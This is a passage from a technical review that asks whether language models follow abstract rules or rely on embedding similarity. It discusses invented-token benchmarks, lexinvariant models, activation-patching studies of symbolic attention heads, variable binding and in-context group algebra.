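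Here r is the step size, λ the strength of weight decay, h the greatest possible length of the last hidden state, and p the highest probability the model gives either token. Once the model has learned not to predict these tokens, p is close to zero and the factor is about 1 − rλ. If r is 0.001 and λ is 0.1, the distance after 100,000 steps is less than 0.005 per cent of its initial value. In models that use one table for input and output, the input embeddings collapse too. Lazić and colleagues also found that Gemma 3's unused tokens were a poor starting point for fine-tuning, so reserved tokens make bad test symbols even though no text has ever contained them.

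### What pretraining changed

With random new tokens, a smaller T5 without any pretraining scored 90.2 per cent on familiar uses and 87.4 per cent on new ones, compared with 80.2 and 32.6 per cent for the fully pretrained version. One training sentence per word was therefore enough for this architecture to generalize to new uses, and something about pretraining hindered this.

The damage did not grow steadily with the amount of pretraining, although Kim and colleagues describe it as growing. Accuracy on new uses fell to 60 per cent after 50 million tokens of Wikipedia, rose to 92 after 100 million and was 84 after a billion. The gap between familiar and new uses never exceeded 9 points in these models. It reached 48 points only in the fully pretrained model, which was also trained on a different collection of text.

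Pretraining has benefits beyond making the test words familiar. Orhan (2021), in *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, found that pretraining only on other languages, or only on computer code, also improved results on COGS, an English benchmark. The English word "hedgehog" must have been rare in that pretraining data.

### The replication

*The Validity of Evaluation Results* (Sun, Williams and Hupkes, 2023) repeated the test with invented strings and extended it to two more benchmarks. SCAN turns commands such as "turn left after jump twice" into sequences of actions, and GeoQuery turns questions about geography into database queries. The table gives accuracy with the original words and with pronounceable invented ones. T5 and BART are pretrained, while the transformer and the LSTM, an older type of network, were trained only on the benchmarks.

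| Model | COGS | SCAN, "turn left" | GeoQuery, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 82.9 → 50.0 | 70.3 → 20.0 | 54.1 → 43.3 |
| BART | 78.6 → 44.5 | 63.1 → 37.7 | 48.2 → 40.8 |
| Transformer | 56.1 → 57.6 | 64.8 → 60.4 | 37.9 → 37.5 |
| LSTM | 21.3 → 22.6 | 61.1 → 69.4 | 35.8 → 35.9 |

On SCAN, the replacement moved T5 from first to last among these four. Its score on the ordinary COGS test stayed at 99.7 per cent, but that test contains none of the replaced words.

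If a model trained from scratch has one vocabulary entry per word, changing "hedgehog" to "bahufowu" only renames an entry, so its scores should not change. T5 and BART lose a familiar embedding and also have to process a word split into several pieces. The replication shows that the tasks themselves did not become harder, but it can't separate the effects of these two changes. Neural-BTG, a system designed for this kind of generalization, was an exception among the models without pretraining and lost 10 to 13 points on an ordinary random split of GeoQuery.

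### Is the vector to blame?

New tokens avoid the problem of word pieces, but a random vector may be so unlike anything the network has processed that the first layers distort it. Even a general rule would then give the wrong answer. Kim and colleagues used the software's default random values, which need not resemble the embeddings that T5 had learned.

*Large Language Models as General Pattern Machines* (2023) gives good reason to take this seriously. The researchers made 100 new embeddings for a version of Google's PaLM with 8 billion parameters. They drew each component at random to match the real embeddings:

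new component = average + k × spread × random number

Each component of a new vector was the average of that component across PaLM's vocabulary, plus k times its standard deviation times a random number from a standard normal distribution. The model then had to continue patterns such as "1, 2, 2, 1" and "3, 4, 4, 3", with a new vector in place of each number. With k = 1, it did about as well as with its learned embeddings. With k = 2, which doubles the typical distance from the average, it did worse.

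The patterns were the same in both conditions, so the drop at k = 2 came from the vectors, not from a missing rule. The success at k = 1 is evidence against a purely associative account, because the model had never learned a response to any of these vectors. But each line contained only two different symbols, so repeating one at random would be right half the time.

The objection suggests several controls:

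- Match the length and spread of the new vectors to those of real embeddings.
- Repeat the test with several random draws, since one draw may happen to lie near a helpful or harmful word. The PaLM result averages over three.
- Include a task that the token should pass whether or not the model has the rule, such as the familiar uses in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

T5's result with random tokens is informative by the last of these standards. If the network could not process a random vector, it should have failed on both kinds of sentence, but it got 79 per cent of the familiar uses right. Fine-tuning may have adapted the network to the vector only in the kind of sentence it practised, so the result does not fully answer the objection. It does show that how T5 handled a word depended heavily on the word's starting embedding.

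A network can handle random vectors better than familiar words whose vectors mislead it. In *Analyzing machine-learned representations*, Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues (2019) trained InferSent, a recurrent network that reads fixed, pretrained word vectors, on comparisons such as "X is more cheerful than Y" implies "Y is less cheerful than X". Its accuracy was 82.0 per cent with nouns it had never seen in training and 83.2 per cent with random vectors. When familiar adjectives replaced the nouns, accuracy was 49.3 per cent, no better than a method that ignores word order.

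### A little experience

Another control is to train the new token's embedding on neutral examples before the test, so that it fits the network. *Investigating Novel Verb Learning in BERT* (2020) taught BERT invented verbs such as "dax" from sentences whose other content words were blanked out. It trained only the weights added for the new words, so the rest of the network could not learn the tested rule from these sentences. *Investigating grammatical abstraction in language models using few-shot learning* (2024) similarly trains only the representations of new nouns. It notes that in earlier work BERT had needed up to 50 rounds of training, at a high learning rate, to distinguish new nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs.

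But training a model on new tokens can bring back the similarity to known words that the test was meant to remove. In *Abstraction via exemplars?* (2023), as BERT learned new words, their embeddings moved towards those of known words in the same category. The researchers then gave other new tokens random vectors from the region that known nouns or verbs occupy, and BERT used these tokens correctly well above chance without any training on them. So if a model passes the test after training on a new token, it may be relying on the token's similarity to known words, and the embeddings need to be checked again after training.

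The exposure also has to be balanced. Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues trained InferSent on two types of comparison but showed it some phrases in only one type. In the other type, it was right 61 to 68 per cent of the time with these phrases, compared with 96 per cent for phrases it had never seen. Unbalanced exposure may have contributed to T5's failure on COGS, where fine-tuning showed each new token in only one sentence, repeated about 400 times. It can't be the whole explanation, because the smaller T5 without pretraining also saw only one use of each token and mostly generalized.

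### When the weights are closed

Nobody outside the company can add an embedding to a model that is available only through a website or programming interface. The usual substitutes work through the text:

| Substitute | What it removes | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Invented word | Experience of the whole word | Embeddings of its pieces; context |
| Altered spelling | The usual token | Recognizable pieces; context |
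| Invented language | Familiar words and word order | Embeddings of the symbols; an explanation in ordinary language |

The pieces of an invented word may resemble those of real words, but this seemed to make little difference in Kim and colleagues' experiment, where T5 did about as well with random strings such as "dvalcxw" as with pronounceable ones.

Context is harder to remove. In "The girl saw the bahufowu", the surrounding words show that "bahufowu" is a noun and an object. After a few layers its hidden state may resemble that of "hedgehog" in the same sentence, whatever embedding it started with, so an association learned for hidden states can still carry over. This applies to new random tokens too. *Lexinvariant Language Models* (Huang, Zelikman and colleagues, 2023) reports that a model trained with fresh random embeddings for every text could identify the real token behind each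 symbol of an enciphered English text. Altered spelling is the weakest substitute, since both the remaining pieces and the context indicate the original word.

### Invented languages

*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) described invented languages to language models without giving any examples of correct output. It tested GPT-4o, OLMo, a Llama model without instruction training, and Qwen with and without written reasoning, running each model 50 times on each rule. None of these is a current frontier model, so their failures are weak evidence about newer systems.

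One group of tasks tested whether the models were following a rule or echoing the prompt. The models had to write an ordinary English story, an English story after seeing a list of rare letter pairs, or a story in a language built from those pairs. In GPT-4o's stories, the rare pairs made up a median of 0, 0.2 and 57 per cent of all letter pairs, respectively. The second and third prompts contained the same list, so seeing it can't explain the difference between those two conditions. Llama's results did not differ reliably between the second and third conditions.

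The hardest tasks were two translations. The first combined about 15 requirements, such as word endings that marked one tense in the source language and another in the target. All the models came closer to the correct translation than random strings did. The second had about 17 requirements and used mainly digits and punctuation, so that the correct answer shared no characters with the prompt. Qwen with reasoning reached a median similarity to the correct answer of 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1, and sometimes gave the exact answer. GPT-4o reached 0.06, and OLMo and Llama scored 0.

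The researchers searched eight large training collections for 19 strings from their prompts and answers to check whether the models could have seen the answers before. One string appeared, but only in unrelated contexts. They also used the collections to predict how 12 versions of the translation prompts would continue, and only one version yielded a token from the correct answer. The collections include OLMo's training data but not GPT-4o's, which OpenAI has not published. Still, the models are unlikely to have recalled the answers from training.

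Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that the models form abstractions based on the meaning of the instructions. The results are evidence against copying familiar sequences of text, but they don't rule out the broader mechanism of association through embeddings, because the prompts explained each rule in ordinary English, and digits and punctuation marks have well-trained embeddings. The drop in performance on the second translation is also ambiguous, because the models may have had trouble with the symbols rather than the rule. In an exploratory comparison, the tasks that tokenizers split into the most tokens tended to be the hardest.

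### Checking errors against similarity

A single average error rate over all new tokens hides how errors vary with similarity, which would best distinguish the explanations. If the network extends answers to similar tokens, it should make more errors on test tokens that are less similar to the training tokens with the same right answer. If it has learned an abstract rule, its errors should not depend on this similarity, as long as it can process the tokens and tell them apart.

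Peng, Uselis and colleagues, in *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*, used a comparable approach for CLIP, a type of model that matches images with text. They sorted test items by how many of their combinations had occurred in training, and accuracy fell steadily as the overlap shrank. They measured overlap in the data, but the same analysis works for embeddings:

1. Compute each test token's cosine similarity to the training tokens with the same right answer, and separately to those with a different one. First subtract the average embedding, because a component shared by all tokens would make them look alike.
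2. Give the model a control task, such as using the token in a familiar way, and set aside the tokens that fail it.
3. Compare error rates across levels of similarity, among tokens with similar frequency and the same number of pieces.

This test needs many tokens to detect a weak correlation. With only 21, as in Kim and colleagues' experiment, a correlation must exceed about 0.43 in absolute value to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

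With open weights, researchers can also set the similarity themselves. Let u be the direction of a training token's embedding and q a random direction perpendicular to it, both with length 1. Then

new vector = c u + √(1 − c²) q

has length 1 and a cosine of exactly c with the training token. Multiplying it by the length of a typical embedding makes it an ordinary size. As c goes from 0.9 to 0, only the direction changes, so a rise in errors can't come from vectors that are too long or too short. It could still come from directions that the network handles badly, which is why the control task has to accompany every value of c.

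If the error rate does not vary with the similarity of the input embeddings, this is evidence against association through those embeddings. The network could still be associating tokens through their hidden states, which context may have made similar. Repeating the analysis at later layers does not settle this, because a network that follows an abstract rule may also give similar hidden states to all the tokens the rule applies to.

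## Looking for input-independent variables inside a model

Researchers with access to a model's weights can test its hidden states directly by activation patching. Körner and colleagues used this method to change a model's translation of "skirt" to "mill". Researchers can also use it to test whether a vector stands for a role, such as "the first word of the line", regardless of which word fills it.

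### A worked pair of prompts

Suppose a model sees two complete examples of a pattern and has to finish a third:

- *ABA prompt*: "dog pen dog", "sun box sun", "hat key". The correct next word is "hat".
- *ABB prompt*: "cup lamp lamp", "fish road road", "tree coin". The correct next word is "coin".

The two prompts have no words in common. The researcher runs the model on the ABB prompt and saves a vector from the last position, for example the output of one attention head. Then the researcher runs the model on the ABA prompt, puts the saved vector in place of the corresponding one, and lets the remaining layers finish. The answer depends on what the saved vector contains:

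| Content of the saved vector | Answer to the ABA prompt after patching |
|---|---|
| The role "same as the second word" | key |
| The answer itself | coin |
| A pull towards words that resemble those in the ABB prompt | coin, or a related word such as "money" |
| A pattern that works only with the words of the ABB prompt | hat, or no consistent answer |
| Nothing relevant to the task | hat |

The answer "key" does not occur in the ABB prompt, so the vector from that prompt can have supplied only the role, and the word itself must have come from the ABA prompt. However, a model disrupted by the patch might also answer "key" because it is the most recent word, so the reverse patch is a necessary control. In that patch, a vector from the ABA prompt should change the answer to the ABB prompt from "coin" to "tree".

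Researchers often measure the change in the model's scores instead of its final answer:

effect = (score of key − score of hat, after patching) − (score of key − score of hat, before patching)

Suppose "hat" and "key" score 9 and 6 before patching and 8 and 7 afterwards. The score for "key" minus the score for "hat" rises from −3 to −1, so the effect is −1 − (−3) = 2. This is the predicted direction, but the model still answers "hat". A head with a positive effect therefore contributes to the choice of role but may not determine the answer.

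### Three kinds of head in Llama

*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* used this measure on Llama 3.1 70B. After two examples made of random tokens, such as "iac ilege iac", the model completed the third correctly 95 per cent of the time. Choosing one of the two available tokens at random would give 50 per cent. The researchers propose that three kinds of attention head produce the answer in sequence:

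- *Symbol abstraction heads*, in early layers, compare the third token of each example with the first two, using dot products. They pass on the position of the matching token instead of its identity. The second "iac" thus receives a vector that marks it as an A.
- *Symbolic induction heads*, in middle layers, work at the end of the prompt. They attend to the third token of each complete example, where they find the mark for A, and predict that the next token will also be an A.
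- *Retrieval heads*, in later layers, use this prediction to find the A of the unfinished example and copy it to the output.

If this account is right, the middle step works on roles alone and the rule is abstract.

Unlike the worked pair, the researchers' two prompts contained the same tokens. The ABA prompt ended in "ks ixe" and the ABB prompt in "ixe ks", so the correct answer to both was "ks". Copying the answer from one to the other would change nothing, whereas copying the role should favour "ixe". Patches did favour "ixe" in the two places the account predicts, the third token of each example in early layers and the end of the prompt in middle layers. To find the retrieval heads, the researchers patched between prompts that followed the same rule but had their last two tokens swapped. These patches had their effect in later layers.

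The researchers then disabled the heads of each kind, starting with those that had the largest effects. The probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. When they instead disabled random heads, or the heads with the smallest effects in the same layers, the probability fell to zero only after they had disabled almost all of the model's 5,120 heads. The model therefore needs the identified heads for this task, though it may also need them for many other tasks.

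### Do the roles depend on the tokens?

Using the same tokens in both prompts rules out a copied answer, but it leaves open whether the vectors would work with other tokens. The researchers therefore checked whether two outputs of a head were similar when the role was the same or when the token was the same. The table gives the correlation between the observed similarities and each prediction:

| Heads | Similar if the role is the same | Similar if the token is the same |
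|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Symbolic induction | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Retrieval | 0.11 | 0.35 |

The first two kinds of head mainly represent roles, but they also retain some information about the tokens, especially the abstraction heads. An early version of *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* concludes that Llama probably only approximates the proposed mechanism. It suggests that this information about the tokens might explain why language models' reasoning depends partly on what they are reasoning about.

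The researchers also trained a decoder to tell ABA from ABB using the outputs of these heads. For both abstraction and induction heads, it was more than 98 per cent accurate on prompts made from entirely different tokens. Part of each output must therefore represent the pattern the same way across tokens. But as Sawant and Krejčí note in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a model may not use the information a decoder can read. Later layers might instead respond to the part of the output that depends on the token, which can only be tested by patching between prompts with different tokens.

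### Patching between different tokens

In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, Wessel (2026) ran that test on three smaller models, which are much less reliable when the prompt contains few examples. Gemma 2-2B completed 17 per cent of ABA prompts correctly after one example and 99 per cent after ten. Wessel copied the outputs of the symbolic induction heads from prompts with ten examples into prompts with one example of the same rule.

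In Llama 3.1-8B, this raised accuracy on ABA from 60 to 83 per cent, whether or not the two prompts shared tokens. On ABB, accuracy reached 83 per cent with shared tokens and 81 without. The effect depended more on the tokens in the other two models. On ABA, patches between prompts without shared tokens achieved 69 per cent of the full effect in Gemma and 52 per cent in Qwen 3-4B. Wessel suggests that the heads in these models carry both an abstract signal and a token-specific one.

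In that experiment, both prompts followed the same rule, so the patch strengthened a role but did not change it. In another experiment, the receiving prompt contained only two tokens and no examples, so nothing in it indicated a rule. Gemma then tended to repeat the first token after a patch from an ABA prompt and the second after a patch from an ABB prompt. Patching 16 of its 208 heads raised accuracy from 1 to 56 per cent for ABA and from 8 to 73 per cent for ABB. Here the two prompts did share tokens, and nine of the 16 heads were retrieval heads, which carry information about tokens. However, patching the retrieval heads alone raised ABA accuracy to only 18 per cent.

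The clearest evidence comes from averaging. Wessel averaged the output of each of 29 heads over many correctly answered prompts, which should largely cancel out the effects of individual tokens, and summed the averages into one vector for each rule. These are called function vectors because adding one to a model's activations on a new prompt can make the model perform the task. On new prompts without examples, the ABA vector raised accuracy from 1 to 86 per cent, and the ABB vector raised it from 11 to 89 per cent. Random vectors of the same length reduced accuracy to 0.5 per cent. When Wessel added the function vectors but disabled the retrieval heads, accuracy fell to 13 per cent for ABA and 29 per cent for ABB.

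This is the outcome that "key" represents in the worked pair. The added vector selects a role, and the retrieval heads copy the token from the new prompt. But Wessel multiplied the vectors by 25 before adding them, so the experiment shows what Gemma's later layers can do with a signal that strong. They may respond differently to the much weaker signal they normally receive.

### How general is the mechanism?

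The original researchers looked for the three kinds of head in 13 models from four families. All the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models had them and performed nearly perfectly after ten examples. The GPT-2 models performed poorly and showed no robust sign of abstraction heads. Their size may not be the only reason, since *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (2025) reports that even a two-layer model can learn an abstract template if it trains on sequences built from such templates.

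The same three stages appeared in Llama 3.1 70B when it completed letter sequences and word analogies. The heads used for letter sequences overlapped a fair amount with those used for ABA and ABB. For word analogies, the overlap was low, even between synonyms and antonyms. The model may therefore use one general strategy but different heads for different relations.

ABA and ABB are also very simple. Wessel compares the task to a table with three columns and a copying step. Every example has the same length, so "an A" and "the token in first place" are equivalent. In a variant with four-token patterns, the symbolic induction heads located the relevant tokens mainly by their position within the example. A rule based on position is still abstract, because position doesn't depend on which tokens are used, but it might fail if the examples varied in length.

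Other tasks with examples in the prompt may not involve variables. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) studied models with three to four billion parameters sorting short sentences into two classes. It concluded that learning from examples is retrieval in this setting.

### Separate heads for tokens and meanings

Even if a model has heads that follow a rule, it may have reached a particular answer another way. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* found two ways of copying text in models with seven to eight billion parameters. The researchers used words of several tokens, such as "waxwing", which the tokenizer splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". They patched each head's output just before the model was to repeat the word, and measured the effect on the second token, "ax". A head that copies one token at a time should mainly affect the first token, so a head that raises the probability of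 "ax" this early may be carrying the whole word.

They found such concept heads, mostly in early to middle layers, with little overlap with the heads that were best at copying single tokens (token heads). Before the model repeats a word, token heads attend to the word's next token, while concept heads attend to the end of the word.

Disabling the token heads in Llama 2 7B ruined its ability to copy lists of random tokens but left translation, synonyms and antonyms intact. Disabling the concept heads harmed those three tasks, but the model could still copy random tokens. It could copy lists of ordinary English words with either set of heads disabled, because the other set could do the copying. The contrast was less clear in Pythia, an older model, and weaker for words that consist of a single token.

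A model could therefore copy an English word correctly by matching tokens or by representing the word's meaning, and the second method depends more on similarity. After finding the heads that match tokens, a researcher still has to disable them and see whether the answer changes. Random tokens make a better test than words because representing meaning helps little in copying them.

Patching also separated the operation from the word it applies to. When the researchers copied the outputs of concept heads from a Spanish–Italian translation of "child" into a Japanese–Chinese translation of another word, the model produced the Chinese word for "child". When they instead copied the outputs of the heads that produce function vectors from a French–English prompt into a German–Russian one, the model translated the German word into English. The target language thus behaves like a variable that the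 model can set independently of the word.

### How a model learns to bind variables

In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) tracked how a similar separation developed during training. Variable binding means connecting a variable to its current value. They trained a transformer with 37.8 million parameters on programs with lines such as "k=2", "j=k" and "w=j". To give the value of w, the model has to follow the chain back to 2. Each program had 17 lines, with chains of up to four steps and other chains that were irrelevant.

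At first the model guessed digits and was right about 12 per cent of the time. Accuracy then jumped to 56 per cent because the model had learned to choose the number on the first or second line, where long chains tended to start. Much later it learned to follow the chains, and accuracy rose above 99.9 per cent.

To trace a value, Wu and colleagues changed the number at the start of the chain in a copy of the program and patched hidden states from the copy into the original run. If the model then gave the new number, the patched vector had carried the value. In programs where the shortcut would fail, the value moved from line to line along the chain, mainly in layers 6 to 9 of 12. In most programs with the answer on the first line, the value went straight to the end of the text in the early layers. The model had therefore kept the shortcut, and the general mechanism overrode it only where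 it would fail.

This shortcut depends on position and not on similar embeddings, but an associative mechanism could survive in the same way behind near-perfect accuracy.

Wu and colleagues also located the parts of the hidden states that represent numbers and variable names. Swapping only the number part between two programs changed the answer as predicted in 92 per cent of cases, and swapping only the name part did so in 87 per cent. The model therefore stores a variable's name and its value separately enough for researchers to change one without the other. But all 26 letters were common in training, so the experiment doesn't show that the model could bind a value to a new symbol.

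### Is a shared direction a variable?

These experiments support abstract rules because tokens with the same role receive similar vectors, and later layers respond to what the vectors have in common. But an associative mechanism also relies on similar hidden states. The difficulty is easiest to see with word classes. Suppose that all nouns share a direction and later layers read only that direction. Take these vectors:

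- dog: (1, 2)
- democracy: (1, −1)
- bark, as a verb: (0, 2)

The first number in each embedding marks nouns, so a readout with weights (1, 0) gives "dog" and "democracy" a score of 1 and "bark" a score of 0. Yet "dog" has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with "bark" and −0.32 with "democracy".

One answer is that the nouns get the same score through similarity, because their vectors have a component in common. A new word with that component would get the same score without any training, and would lose it if we removed the component, so all three links of the associative chain are present.

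The other answer is that the direction is a variable, because the readout does not depend on anything that distinguishes one noun from another. The strong resemblance between "dog" and "bark" does not affect the readout. On this view, calling the nouns similar only restates that the network treats them alike.

Any rule can pass for similarity if we define two inputs as similar whenever the rule gives them the same output. Hahn and Chater (1998) reject such definitions in *Similarity and rules* because similarity normally comes in degrees and is greatest between identical things. By contrast, the readout treats "dog" as exactly as similar to "democracy" as it is to itself.

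Hahn and Chater distinguish rules from similarity by how a mind compares a new item with stored knowledge. A rule such as "if it barks and is furry, it is a dog" mentions only a few properties, and an animal either meets the condition or doesn't. When judging by similarity, the mind finds that the animal resembles a remembered dog to some degree, and the memory is as detailed as the new impression. By this standard, the noun direction is abstract enough for a rule, since it omits everything about a word except whether it is a noun. But it may not provide a strict condition, because a word could have 0.6 of the noun component. A cut-off would turn that score into a yes or no, though Hahn and Chater note that similarity-based methods can use one too.

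They would accept neither answer for an ordinary network, because it passes its inputs through weights without comparing them with a stored rule or example. Similar inputs lead to similar outputs only as similar rocks make similar splashes. This argument predates transformers, where attention does compare each token with stored vectors of other tokens. It therefore applies better to the readout than to the attention heads in Llama.

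Other psychologists doubt that there is a sharp boundary between rules and similarity. *Rule and similarity as prototype concepts* describes a continuum from rules that a person can state and that use only a few features to comparisons of whole objects. We can move the readout along part of this continuum by gradually increasing its second weight from zero. Hahn (2005), in *Is this what the debate on rules was about?*, objects that a related proposal defines rules by a consequence of using them. Marcus (2005), in *Opposites detract*, argues that rules and similarity are not opposites and can operate at the same time, as the two routes for copying seem to do.

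### A usable criterion

The two answers agree about what the readout does, so no experiment on the readout alone can decide between them. What experiments can establish is how a token comes to have the shared direction, and whether later layers really ignore the rest of the vector. It is reasonable to call a direction a variable if it meets four conditions:

1. Changing only this direction changes the role that the model assigns to a token.
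2. Changing the rest of the vector may change which token the model outputs, but not the role.
3. Both results hold equally well for tokens with similar and dissimilar embeddings.
4. A token can acquire the direction through its relations to other tokens, whatever its input embedding.

The second and third conditions detect incomplete abstraction. Suppose the readout has weights (1, 0.2) and counts any word that scores above 0.5 as a noun. "Dog" scores 1.4, "democracy" 0.8 and "bark" 0.4, so all three answers are right. But a noun with the vector (1, −3) also scores 0.4, so the network misclassifies it. The second component also influenced the first three scores, but the error appears only with an unusual noun.

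The fourth condition distinguishes the noun category from the roles A and B in ABA and ABB. If a new word receives the noun direction because its input embedding resembles those of other nouns, the network has a general category but assigns words to it by similarity, and the later layers only use the result. In the experiments on Llama, "ks" was an A in one prompt and a B in the other. Its input embedding was the same in both, so its role must have come from its relations to the other tokens.

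Llama 3.1-8B also nearly meets the first two conditions, since patches worked about as well between prompts with no shared tokens as between prompts with some. Researchers could check the third condition by sorting such patches by how similar the tokens are. However, all the tokens in these experiments had learned embeddings, so a stricter test would use a model trained on symbols that change from one text to the next.

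## Training and building networks so that embeddings cannot hold the answer

The tokens in the Llama experiments had learned embeddings, which an associative mechanism could always use. Researchers can instead train a network in which a token's embedding has no stable connection with the right answer, rather than check afterwards whether a model relied on its embeddings. They can give the token a new vector or a new meaning in every text, or keep its vector away from the part of the network that learns the rule.

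### A new vector for every token in every text

Huang and colleagues call a language model lexinvariant if renaming the tokens of a text never changes the text's probability. For any one-to-one replacement π of tokens by tokens,

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(π(x₁), …, π(xₙ)).

With letters as tokens, such a model gives "a big banana" and "e cop cekeke" the same probability.

To build one, they removed the table of learned embeddings from an ordinary transformer. Before each training text, they drew a random vector for every token:

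E(x) ~ N(0, I)

This means that each component is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Every k in a text gets the same vector, but in the next text k gets a different one. The same vectors also serve as the output vectors. If T is the transformer, the model's probability for a text is an average over all possible draws:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = average over E of T(E(x₁), …, E(xₙ)).

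This average cannot depend on the identity of the tokens. Take the texts "aab" and "bba". In one draw, a gets the vector u and b gets v, so "aab" enters the network as u, u, v. An equally likely draw gives v to a and u to b, so "bba" enters as u, u, v. Every draw for one text can be paired in this way with a draw for the other, so the averages are equal. This holds for any transformer weights, so training can't change it. In a single draw, though, the outputs for the two texts may still differ by chance.

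A lexinvariant model can still learn rules about sameness, because renaming a letter everywhere turns YY into ZZ, and both are doubled letters. The networks that could not tell YY from YZ had a more damaging invariance, because it covered swapping the letters in the second position alone, which turns a doubled letter into two different ones.

The network can also learn to copy, but only in a general way. To repeat k, it has to produce a hidden state that matches a vector drawn for this one text. It can't have learned a separate response for k from earlier texts, so it has to get the vector from the input.

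### Learning the symbols again from each text

A lexinvariant model starts every text with no information about which symbol is which. Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a language that has only two texts, "babbbb" and "ababab", both equally likely. After "aba", the model can't predict whether the next letter is b, as in "ababab", or a, as in "babbbb" with the letters exchanged. If it is b, only "ababab" fits, and the rest of the text is certain.

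They proved that this works for any language if the text is long enough. Let d be the size of the vocabulary and T the length of the text. The theorem concerns an ideal model that averages over all possible renamings. With high probability, the average difference between its predictions and those of a model that knows the language is at most ε once

T ≥ (d / ε⁴) × logarithmic factors.

The difference is the sum of the gaps between the two sets of probabilities, so it ranges from 0 to 2. For ε = 0.4, d/ε⁴ is 5,000 tokens for a vocabulary of 128 characters and 1.25 million for a vocabulary of 32,000 word pieces, not counting the logarithmic factors. Shorter texts may be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find the ideal model.

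The researchers then trained lexinvariant and ordinary transformers with 150 million parameters on the Pile, a large mixed collection of text. After 511 characters, the lexinvariant model had a perplexity of 3.38, compared with 2.00 for the ordinary one. A perplexity of 2 corresponds to choosing between two equally likely characters. At the start of a text, the gap was about nine times the ordinary model's perplexity. It narrowed faster on computer code, whose structure is more regular, and much more slowly with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

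The invariance explains part of the difficulty with large vocabularies. Tokens that have not yet occurred in a text are interchangeable, so the model has to give them all the same probability. After 511 tokens, more than 31,000 of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary still have not occurred. The model may predict that a new noun should come next, but it cannot predict which of these tokens that noun is.

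### How similarity returns in the hidden states

To follow how the network deciphered text, Huang and colleagues trained a probe to read the real letter from the last layer's hidden states. In one test text, z replaced every b. When Joe first carries a "zat", the word could be "bat", "hat", "cat" or "mat". Once his "zat" flies "zackward" in the wind, only b is plausible, and the probe's answer narrowed accordingly. The letters the probe recovered from the last part of each enciphered text were 99.6 per cent correct on average.

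The random vectors therefore remove the similarity between symbols only at the input. The probe used one fixed set of weights for all texts, so the hidden states of symbols that stand for b must have something in common, although their input embeddings don't. The network can then apply a response it has learned for b to any symbol that stands for b. But it must first use a procedure that works for any symbol to produce these shared features, because the only information it receives about the symbols is where each one recurs.

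Huang and colleagues also gave both models a task where deciphering doesn't help. The text lists arbitrary pairs such as A→2 and C→4, then gives C again, and the model has to answer 4. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the models trained on the Pile.

| Vocabulary | How symbols were chosen | Ordinary | Lexinvariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | All equally likely | 48.5 | 91.8 |
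| Characters | By frequency in text | 72.8 | 91.0 |
| 32,000 tokens | All equally likely | 21.5 | 92.1 |
| 32,000 tokens | By frequency in text | 61.2 | 91.0 |

Looking up a symbol doesn't depend on how common it is, and frequency made almost no difference to the lexinvariant models. But the ordinary model with 32,000 tokens did almost three times as well when the symbols were common. One reason may be that the embeddings of rare tokens get little training. Huang and colleagues suggest another for the character models, which is that a model can gain by guessing the most common letters. This may be why an ordinary character model trained on Wikipedia beat its lexinvariant counterpart, by 75.6 to 63.5 per cent, when the symbols followed their natural frequencies. All these models are tiny by current standards, so the ordinary models' scores are weak evidence of what larger ones can do.

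### Algebra with changing symbols

English has stable patterns that let a model recover the original letters. *In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) removed stable meanings by randomly assigning new ones to the transformer's same 16 tokens in each text.

The tokens stood for the elements of mathematical groups. A group is a set with an operation that combines any two elements to give an element of the same set. The hours of a clock under addition are an example. One element, the identity, leaves the others unchanged, and every element has an inverse that cancels it. The operation is also associative, meaning (xy)z always equals x(yz).

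In one text, the letters d, k, p and c might stand for 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a four-hour clock. Then kk = p because 1 + 1 = 2, and kc = d because 1 + 3 wraps around to 0. In the next text, k may stand for 0, so kk = k. There are about 29 billion ways to assign a different token from a set of 16 to each element of a ten-element group, so a network cannot feasibly learn the answers for each assignment separately.

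If the text ends with "kc =", the model could find the answer d in several ways:

- *Copying*: the text has already given kc = d.
- *Commutative copying*: the text has given ck = d, and the model assumes that the order doesn't matter.
- *Cancellation*: the text has given kk = p, kp = c and kd = k. In a group, combining k with different elements always gives different results. This rules out p, c and k, so only d remains.
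- *Associativity*: the text has given kk = p, kp = c and pp = d. Then kc = k(kp) = (kk)p = pp = d.

Questions that contain the identity also have a shortcut. If dk = k appears earlier in the text, then d is the identity, so the answer to "dc =" must be c.

Todd and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on texts of 200 such facts. At that length, the model can answer about 90 per cent of the questions by copying, so they tested it on questions where neither the fact nor its reverse appeared in the text. Its accuracy on these questions rose suddenly during training and ended nearly perfect. It was also nearly perfect on three eight-element groups that were not in the training data.

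Given enough facts, the model also did very well on a semigroup, a structure that is associative but need not have an identity or inverses. It did much worse on quasigroups, which allow cancellation but need not be associative. Its accuracy on them never exceeded 50 per cent when copying was impossible, but it reached 100 per cent on the questions that could be solved by cancellation alone. The model had therefore learned a method of cancellation that it could apply outside the groups it was trained on.

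### Three methods inside the model

To find out how the model copied, Todd and colleagues patched the output of each attention head from a text where copying was possible into one where it was not. One head raised the probability of the copied answer by 0.91 on average, and no other head raised it by more than 0.08. The same head was responsible for commutative copying, with an effect of 0.48.

The head's method does not depend on particular tokens, but it can be invalid in groups where the order of the elements matters, such as the rotations and reflections of a square. In tests of commutative copying on groups of this type, 97 per cent of the time the head's top answer was the token it attended to, but its top answer was correct only 32.5 per cent of the time.

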